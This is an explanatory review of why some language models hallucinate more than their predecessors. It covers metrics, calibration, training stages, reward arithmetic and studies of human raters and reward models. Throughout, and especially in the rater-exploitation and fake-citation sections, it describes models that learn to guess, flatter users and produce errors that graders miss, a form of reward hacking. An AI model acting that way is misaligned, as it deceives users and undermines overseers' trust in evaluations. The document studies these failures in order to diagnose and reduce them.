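# Why Some AI Models Hallucinate More Than Their Predecessors: Human Raters, Automated Graders and Other Causes

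## How hallucination is measured and where training could raise it

Large language models sometimes state false things as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Newer models usually know more and reason better than the ones they replace, and many hallucinate less, but some hallucinate more. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, though o3 also answered more of the questions correctly. The public can see figures like these but mostly cannot see which answers the developer rewarded in training, or who or what decided that they were good. Outsiders who want to know why a model got worse therefore have to reason backwards from its errors, and to do that they need to know what the error figures count.

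### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

There are also other kinds of hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a document or instruction the user supplied. A summary that adds a figure missing from its source is unfaithful even if the figure is correct. A model can improve on one kind of error and get worse on the other, so a claim that it "hallucinates more" is hard to interpret unless the task is specified. Models also give wrong answers without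 guessing, by repeating misconceptions common in human writing. Training can make a model guess more often or teach it something false, and these faults probably need different fixes.

### Three outcomes and several error rates

When a factual question has one correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says that it does not know. In SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, another model compares each answer with the reference and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains. Published hallucination rates for short answers are calculated from these counts, but publishers use different denominators.

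Take an imaginary model that faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 50%. Wrong answers make up 30% of all questions. They also make up 60% of the 50 questions that it failed to answer correctly. A third denominator leaves out only the abstentions, as *KGHaluBench* (2026) does in one of its measures, and that gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. All of these describe the same answers. Now give the model two possible successors:

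| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Successor A | 55 | 40 | 5 | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| Successor B | 70 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 26% | 83% |

Successor A is more accurate and hallucinates more, whichever denominator one uses. It answers 15 questions that the original would have left unanswered, with a net increase of 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Successor B gives users fewer false answers to these questions than the original, but when it does not have the right answer, it is much more likely to make one up. Whether B counts as a factuality regression (a rise in hallucination from one model or training stage to the next) depends on which of these two changes one cares about.

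Real models differ this much. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 hard questions from fields such as law, health and software. It adds a class for partly correct answers and defines the hallucination rate as i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p partly correct answers and a abstentions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly, and Haiku about 22%. On the current edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

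Jackson and colleagues also report a single score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The original model in the table would get 20, successor A 15 and successor B 45. They acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models tested.

A model can make far fewer errors without knowing more if it abstains more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The error rate fell almost entirely because the newer model abstained more. Presumably, a new model could also hallucinate more than its predecessor because it is less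 willing to say "I don't know", even if it knows just as much.

Long answers need another unit, because one biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Evaluators usually have a model split the answer into claims and check each one, then report errors per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" both for this measure and for wrong answers as a share of SimpleQA questions. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's error rate per claim was 65% lower than o3's. On SimpleQA without the web, its rate was 40% against o3's 46%, a relative fall of about 13%. Some of the gap between 65% and 13% comes from browsing and the type of question rather than the unit. Errors per claim also don't account for length, so an answer twice as long at the same rate contains twice as many falsehoods.

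All of these figures are somewhat noisy. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty. When people rechecked claims for the GPT-5 card, they agreed with the automated grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Results also depend on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that abstaining is better than being wrong, and a test without that instruction would probably record fewer abstentions. When version 1.1 of their benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Comparing an old model with a new one is therefore safe only on the same version of the same test, with the same prompt and grader.

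### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among answers given with 70% confidence, a calibrated model gets 70% right. Calibration helps show whether a model's errors could have been predicted from its own confidence, which error rates do not show. To separate calibration from accuracy, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two hypothetical models that are both right 90% of the time. If one is well calibrated, users can anticipate many of its errors from its confidence, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers.

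Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to its words, asking it to state a percentage, or observing behaviour such as hedging and declining to answer. These measures can give different results, and users normally see only the last two.

Calibration figures would be very useful for explaining regressions. A rise in wrong answers could mean that the new model has less factual knowledge, or that it has as much but no longer adjusts its answers to its uncertainty, and accuracy alone is not always enough to distinguish the two. Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 was an exception, showing good calibration on multiple-choice questions after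 pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the source of the training signal changes from one stage to the next. Commercial developers describe these stages vaguely, so the clearest example is an open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for their whole pipeline.

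Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. The model learns to predict the next token in text where nobody has marked statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the resulting base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that it is calibrated. The model is therefore prone to hallucinate before any training with rewards, and later stages can teach it to withhold these errors or to state them with confidence.

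Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. The training signal comes from example answers that the model learns to imitate. A person may write these answers, but often another model generates them, in which case the training is called distillation. Olmo 3's examples include synthetic ones with long written-out reasoning.

Preference tuning replaces examples with comparisons. In the classic recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, sets out, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices:

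P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The reward model then scores fresh answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise

average r − β × (distance from the SFT model)

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the model near its starting point. Truth enters these formulas only so far as it influenced somebody's choice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 used DPO.

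Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with a program that checks the final result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. The stages are less orderly in practice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies seldom go through preference training just once, because they keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. A rise in hallucination in a commercial model may therefore not come from any single stage.

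### Whose preferences?

People often talk about "human feedback" as if it were one thing. It covers at least four, and they can go wrong separately.

Paid raters follow the developer's instructions to compare or score answers, usually to questions someone else asked. Product users react to answers to their own questions, for their own reasons, with a thumbs up or by switching to another model. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router, the component that selects the model for each request, partly on such signals, including how often users preferred a response and when they changed models. This does not show that user reactions also trained the models that write the answers. OpenAI says only that its training data include information from "our users or human trainers and researchers", without specifying what each group provided.

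The reward model learns from a limited set of raters' choices, then scores many answers that no person has read. During reinforcement learning, the language model is trained on those scores, not directly on the raters' judgments. If a confident falsehood scores well, the raters may have missed the error, or they may have judged correctly and the reward model may have generalized wrongly from their choices. Hiring better raters would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

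AI judges can replace human raters entirely. Lambert says that much of what is called human feedback is now AI feedback. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists no paid raters in its breakdown of Olmo 3's preference data, which consists of 125,000 pairs from a heuristic that matches stronger models' answers with weaker ones', 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from synthetic conversations. A judge can also supply the reward directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), AI judges scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the average score, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number, as the training reward.

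If hallucination rises after preference tuning, that is evidence that something in the tuning caused the rise, but it implicates human raters only if they supplied the preferences.

### Five candidate causes

- Rater exploitation: raters miss errors in some answers and score them highly, and the model learns to produce more answers of that kind.
- Reinforcement learning with automated graders: the standard reward for short factual questions, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes it, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and an expression of uncertainty, so guessing costs nothing.
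- Distillation: a model that imitates a stronger model may pick up its habit of answering confidently without picking up the knowledge behind the answers.
- Changed training data: new material can contain errors or present facts that the model has not properly learned, and Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination and later raised it.
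- Pressure for longer answers: a reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrication, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues.

These causes overlap. Raters who like long answers could cause a regression by rewarding length, even if they caught every error they tried to check, and distillation is technically also a change of training data. AI judges are the hardest to classify because they are automated graders, but a fluent falsehood can fool them much as it fools a person. Fluent wording is unlikely to affect a program that compares an answer with the correct one, but such a program may still give no credit for "I don't know".

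## What each training signal rewards and what each explanation predicts

Training can unintentionally make a model state more falsehoods if a guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Whether a guess scores better depends on how likely it is to be right, the score for abstaining, and how often the grader detects mistakes. Simple arithmetic with these quantities shows that human raters and automated graders can both reward guessing, but for different reasons.

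### When guessing pays

The standard reward gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the grader never misjudges an answer, a model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Even a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must earn the point, so at least one candidate has a positive chance of earning it, while "I don't know" has none.

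A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. The penalty that produces a given threshold is then

L = t/(1 − t)

A developer who wants the model to guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right should therefore deduct 1 point per error. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues show that the grader can get the same effect by awarding t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and nothing for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

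Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues give, the older o4-mini had 2 percentage points more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but 49 percentage points more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, o4-mini loses its lead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points (2 divided by 49).

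Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score below a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

These benchmarks test models and do not necessarily train them, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still shape models because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores. This influence is slower and more diffuse than that of reinforcement learning, where the same grading scheme can set the reward for every answer. Of the two, only reinforcement learning would produce a jump in hallucination at one identifiable stage of training, because selection by benchmark could raise it at almost any stage.

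To show how selection could favour guessing, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. On a score that subtracts a point for each error, all four improved, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.43 to 0.52. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.

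The experiment makes the selection story plausible. It doesn't show that any particular model got worse because of it.

### The objection that hallucination is structural

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, continues patterns in text and cannot detect when a pattern stops matching the facts, so it will make things up wherever its training text is sparse, under any reward scheme. In their view, "I don't know" is only another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. They also built a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a proposed answer against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. It blocked every false answer in their tests, and they conclude that only external checks of this kind can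 eliminate hallucination.

Even if Ackermann and Emanuilov are right about what it takes to eliminate hallucination, architecture alone cannot explain why one model hallucinates more than its predecessor, since both are usually transformers. They accept that incentives may reduce how often a model guesses, and a factuality regression is a change in that frequency. The success of their oracle shows that an external check is enough to stop false answers, but it doesn't show that rewards have no effect.

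Kalai and colleagues also dispute that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered questions from a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else. This is true, but it is a weak reply to a claim about transformers.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but does not treat hallucination as mainly a problem of confidence. A model with perfect search results can still misread them or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents. The guessing threshold does little to explain these errors, because they don't come from a choice between guessing and abstaining.

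### A rater who misses errors

Now replace the perfect grader with a person who does not always check. Suppose that this rater notices a false answer with probability d, gives 1 to any answer in which they notice no error and 0 to the rest, and scores "I don't know" at u. A guess earns the point if it is right, and also if it is wrong and the rater misses the error. On average it earns

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d

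The table assumes a question that the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly (p = 0.3) and a rater who gives some credit for honesty (u = 0.4). The last row replaces the rater with a standard automated grader, which catches every error but gives no credit for abstaining.

| Who scores the answer | Share of errors caught (d) | A guess earns | "I don't know" earns | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
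| Rater who seldom checks | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Guessing |
| Rater who catches half the errors | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Guessing |
| Rater who catches every error | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Abstaining |
| Automated grader with no credit for abstention | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | Guessing |

A model can exploit human raters only if they miss errors, but an automated grader can encourage guessing even if it never misjudges an answer, as long as it gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. Better fact-checking reverses the incentive from human raters but doesn't change the incentive from an automated grader that already catches every error. That grader has to give credit for abstentions or penalize errors.

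The fact-checking has to be quite good, though. In general, a guess beats an abstention when

d < (1 − u)/(1 − p)

which in this example means any d below about 0.86. A developer who improved the raters' detection rate from 20% to 50% would still be rewarding guesses, might see little benefit, and could wrongly conclude that the raters were not the problem. If d is below 1 − u, here 0.6, a guess pays even when it has no chance of being right, so training would reward pure fabrication.

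Fact-checking also works only if raters value an honest "I don't know". If they catch every error but give abstaining a score of zero, they create the same incentive to guess as the automated grader. This could happen, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

In principle, a developer could leave the checking as it is and tell raters to give abstentions more credit, but when checking is poor, the right amount of credit is hard to set. At d = 0.2, abstaining never earns more on average than answering until u passes 0.8, and at u = 1 it earns more whenever the model is less than certain of its answer. All the useful settings therefore lie in the top fifth of the scale. With perfect checking, the confidence threshold for answering equals u, as in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, and the developer can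 set it anywhere.

*RLHS* (2025) gives some theoretical support for better checking as a cure. It analyses human evaluators who see the later consequences of an answer before they judge it. As they see further ahead, the probabilities of their choices come arbitrarily close to those of an evaluator who sees every consequence. In the terms used here, hindsight raises d. The proof assumes that evaluators choose the better outcome with some random noise, so it offers no guarantee if people ignore what they are shown.

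AI judges can have both faults at once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that they favour longer answers even when these contain errors, and that they often accept fluent falsehoods. Their d is therefore below 1, like a hurried person's. If their instructions give no credit for uncertainty, their u is also close to zero.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model above assumes that a language model can accurately estimate its chance of being right on each question, which may be false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't use its confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

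In the simulation, a well-calibrated model has an error rate of 25%. Cutting this to 5% by abstaining also means discarding 52% of its correct answers. The simulated model's discrimination is 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers. This suggests that some regressions may be trade-offs rather than exploitation. A developer may know that a new model guesses more and accept it because the alternative is to lose many correct answers.

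Another assumption is that training finds whichever behaviour pays best. Experiments suggest that payoffs predict the direction of change much better than its size:

- In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a coding model earned 1 for a program that passed its tests, 0 for a failure and 0.1 for abstaining. It should have abstained only on problems where its chance was below 10%. It abstained on 97.5% of the validation problems, and on all 400 from a second benchmark. Some of this may have been justified if the problems were very hard for it, but the result looks like overshooting.
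- In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the reward was 1 for a right answer and also 1 for an open expression of uncertainty, so abstaining could never lose. The payoffs alone would allow the model to abstain on everything. Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that keeping the confident correct answers was the way to earn the reward with the least change in behaviour.
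- *KARL* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A plain right/wrong reward increased accuracy and eliminated abstention, as the threshold predicts. A reward of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong should have produced guessing above 50% confidence, but the model drifted into abstaining far too much.

A reward of 0.1 for abstaining thus produced more abstention in one experiment than a reward of 1 did in another, with different models and tasks. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse under error penalties. Part of the reason is probably that once every answer the model tries on a question is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so comparing them gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In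 Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a model will become honest as soon as honesty is rewarded slightly more than flattery. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study a learner with an oversimplified idea of what evaluators want. In their main example, the learner can flatter a user by agreeing with a mistaken belief, or it can correct the belief. It assumes that the more evaluators like one response, the less they like the other, so each time honesty fails to please, it takes this as evidence in favour of agreeing. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if evaluators approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time, but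 a higher approval rate for honesty doesn't guarantee this by itself.

They extend the analysis to hallucination. In the worked example with perfect fact-checking, a guess earns 0.30 and an abstention 0.40. Both are below one half, so their learner would keep switching between the two, although abstaining scores higher. It is unclear how far this applies to real training, because reinforcement learning can try both kinds of answer and compare their average rewards. An ordinary algorithm should be able to do this without assuming that the two are opposites. Models also don't reliably follow incentives stated in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues told their four models that errors would carry a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

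Treating the detection rate d as fixed is perhaps the most important simplification, because raters miss some errors much more often than others. An invented citation in a specialist field is harder to catch than a wrong capital city, and a wrong answer with a careful-sounding explanation may be harder to catch than a bare one. Training will favour the errors that raters miss, so d should fall as training goes on. Rater exploitation therefore predicts that the errors left after training should be harder for people to find, which guessing alone does not predict. Training with a program that matches answers against a reference does not favour errors that are hard for people to find.

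Several smaller factors are missing too. Raters sometimes reject true answers, and they usually compare two answers instead of scoring one. The d that matters in training is usually the reward model's, which may be worse than the raters'. In a long answer, every claim has its own p, and a rater would have to check them all. Models can also hedge instead of making a flat assertion or saying "I don't know". Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors as hallucinations, and want models to hedge in proportion to their uncertainty. A grader that recognised such hedges could reward a hedged answer that is better than either option in the table.

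### What each cause predicts

The table below extends this reasoning to all five candidate causes. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. In the distillation column, the "teacher" is the model that the "student" imitates.

| | Rater exploitation | Reinforcement learning with automated graders | Distillation | Changed training data | Pressure for longer answers |
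|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models regress | Those with more training on raters' preferences | Those with more RLVR that gives abstention no credit | Those that imitate a more knowledgeable model | Those with new material that is false or that they learn poorly | Those whose reward rises with length, whoever sets it |
| On which tasks | Claims that raters cannot easily check, such as specialist facts and citations | Short questions with one answer, and others if the habit of guessing spreads | Rare facts that the teacher knows and the student does not | Topics in or near the new material | Biographies, explanations and other open-ended answers |
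| At which stage | Preference tuning | RLVR | SFT, or DPO on another model's answers | Whichever stage adds the material | Usually preference tuning |
| Abstention | Falls if raters mark it down | Falls, possibly to almost nothing | Moves towards the teacher's rate | Falls if the new examples always give an answer | Changes little on short questions |
| Errors per claim | Rise, mainly through errors that people miss | Rise where the model used to abstain | Rise on rare facts | Rise on the affected topics | Stay flat or rise, while errors per answer rise |
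| Length | Rises if raters take detail for quality | No direct pressure on the final answer | Moves towards the teacher's | No fixed direction | Rises |
| Flattery | Rises if raters reward agreement | No change | Moves towards the teacher's | No change unless the material is flattering | No change |
| What should reverse the rise | Better fact-checking, with credit for honest abstention | Credit for abstention, or a penalty for errors | Examples limited to what the student knows | Removing or correcting the material | A reward that does not favour length |

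Much RLVR uses mathematics and code, so predictions that it raises hallucination on factual questions assume that the habit of always answering carries over from one domain to the other. This seems quite likely, because a general tendency to answer is probably easier to learn than one that applies only to algebra, but the payoff calculations can't establish it. RLVR also tends to change how much a model reasons before it answers, so comparing models before and after RLVR may mix two effects. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or reduced abstention, and they think training for usefulness is responsible.

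Flattery seems to be the best single sign of human judgment in the training signal, because agreeing with a user does not help an answer match a reference. But a sharp rise in flattery is at least as likely to come from user feedback as from paid raters, who mostly judge answers to other people's questions and so have less reason to enjoy agreement. A model can also become more flattering for one reason and less accurate for another.

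Abstention is more useful for ruling out causes. If a new model abstains as often as its predecessor on the same short questions but gets more of them wrong, guessing cannot be the whole explanation. The model must have lost some knowledge or learned something false, which points towards the training data. A fall in abstention doesn't identify the cause, because it fits nearly every explanation.

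### Where the causes cannot be told apart

Rater exploitation and pressure for longer answers are the hardest two explanations to tell apart from outputs alone. Both usually appear during preference tuning, and both produce longer answers with more falsehoods. The best test for outsiders is to compare answers of equal length. If the newer model still makes more errors per claim, length alone doesn't fully explain the regression. If the difference disappears, raters may still have caused it by rewarding length.

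Raters who dislike "I don't know" and automated graders that give it no credit both teach a model to abstain less. In an open model, the training stage at which abstention falls can help to tell the two causes apart. If a commercial developer mixes preference training and RLVR, the final model's behaviour may not show which was responsible. AI judges make the causes even harder to distinguish, because training with them should produce almost all the behaviour in the rater column, including errors that sound convincing, even if no human rated the answers.

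Distillation and changed data also overlap, since both can teach a model to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the facts the same and changing only who wrote the examples. Distillation can also hide the other causes. If a teacher learned to exploit raters, a student may copy its confident, flattering style although no rater ever scored the student's answers. Preference tuning can itself be a form of distillation, as it partly was for Olmo 3, whose DPO data included stronger models' answers. Distillation, length and AI judging would explain a rise in hallucination at that stage about equally well.

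*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines invented references without access to the models' training. Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about court cases, scientific literature and medicine, and registered the predictions before running any model. A third of the questions asked for well-known references, a third for real but little-cited ones that the models had probably not memorized, and a third for references that don't exist. If missing knowledge were the only cause of invented references, a model should behave similarly on the last two groups, because it can't produce a correct reference for either. If training had rewarded fabrication, its behaviour on them should differ, because an honest answer is different in each case.

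The results only partly support the incentive explanation. Across twelve saved copies of open models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Length did not explain this, because asking for citations still added 28.4 points compared with asking for an equally long answer in the corrected analysis, and 12.6 points in the analysis Naboulsi had registered. But post-training did not raise fabrication more on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate. With twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, but the effect was still absent after Naboulsi added three more.

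Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, without information about whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. A rater who counted references without looking them up would presumably prefer the same answers, and this would be rater exploitation with d close to zero. However, a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply more references when asked, and would have to invent some. Naboulsi concludes that the two explanations fit the results equally well, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish them.

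## Evidence from human raters and from models trained on their preferences

Audits of raters' judgments can show whether they reward false answers. To show that a model learns to exploit the raters' mistakes, researchers have to train a model and then have a new group of people judge the results, which is slower and much more expensive.

### What people reward

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often people prefer the more accurate of two long answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write two factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one of them by hand. Three annotators without special expertise compared the pairs. About 18% of their judgments were ties. In the rest, they chose the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

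With ties included in the total, the annotators picked the better answer in about 63% of judgments and the doctored one in about 19%. If an annotator who notices no error either calls a tie or picks at random, lucky right choices should be about as common as wrong ones. Subtracting those lucky choices from the 63% leaves roughly 44% of judgments in which the annotator noticed an error and acted on it. This is a crude estimate of the detection rate d, but it is far below the rate at which honest answers would score higher than guesses. In the earlier example, where "I don't know" earned 0.4 points, a detection rate of 0.44 would make a guess worth 0.56 points even if it had no chance of being right.

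The figure in commercial training could be higher or lower. Developers may hire experts or give raters more time. But Findeis and colleagues planted these errors themselves, so no training process had selected them for being hard to spot. A doctored answer could also contain several errors, and a rater needed to spot only one.

AI judges did not reliably do better on the same pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the ground truth 63% of the time when simply told to pick the better text, and 78% with a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first. When it also had a tool that split each answer into claims and checked them by web search, it agreed 81% of the time with the simple prompt and 80% with the longer one. So a developer can raise d fairly easily, at least for errors of this kind, and the wording of the judge's instructions matters nearly as much as the search tool.

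People may also rate answers lower for expressing honest doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four older preference datasets (one of them synthetic, judging by its name) for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

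The raters therefore penalized doubt but did not reward emphatic confidence. A model can still mislead people without sounding emphatic. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the openings of answers to hard trivia questions. The participants were willing to rely on a plain "The answer is..." about 90% of the time, as often as on an emphatic claim of certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

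The penalty on hedging is small, and it might not be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found that emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Raters who rejected hedged texts could therefore have been rejecting wrong answers, and counting phrases can't separate the two. The datasets also don't isolate the comparison most relevant to rater exploitation, between an honest "I'm not sure" and a plain falsehood.

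Raters are also inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce a judgment on the spot without holding any real opinion. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model.) Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas random inconsistency would mostly average out over a large dataset. Their ratings concern values, where there may be no fact to look up, but a rater who has no time to check a date is in a similar position and has to judge the answer on something other than whether the date is correct.

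### What the reward model adds

A language model trained on a reward model's scores can also exploit faults that no rater has. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults by giving people and models the same pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer exaggerated one of five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). A language model had rewritten both answers, so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

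Four open reward models and three AI judges then evaluated the pairs. Across all the traits, the model's preference conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The presence of a trait correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Some of the conflict is probably noise, since a majority of three people is not a very stable standard.

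The size of the gap depended on the trait. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. The AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75–85% of the time. Increased flattery is therefore weaker evidence that a model was trained on human judgments, because the model may have learned it from an AI judge.

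Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This very slight preference could have arisen because knowledgeable answers contain technical terms, but the reward models learned a strong preference for jargon itself. Adding synthetic comparisons in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated trait cut the overall conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%, so better data can fix some of the problem without better raters. However, the added data slightly increased conflict over flattery and lists.

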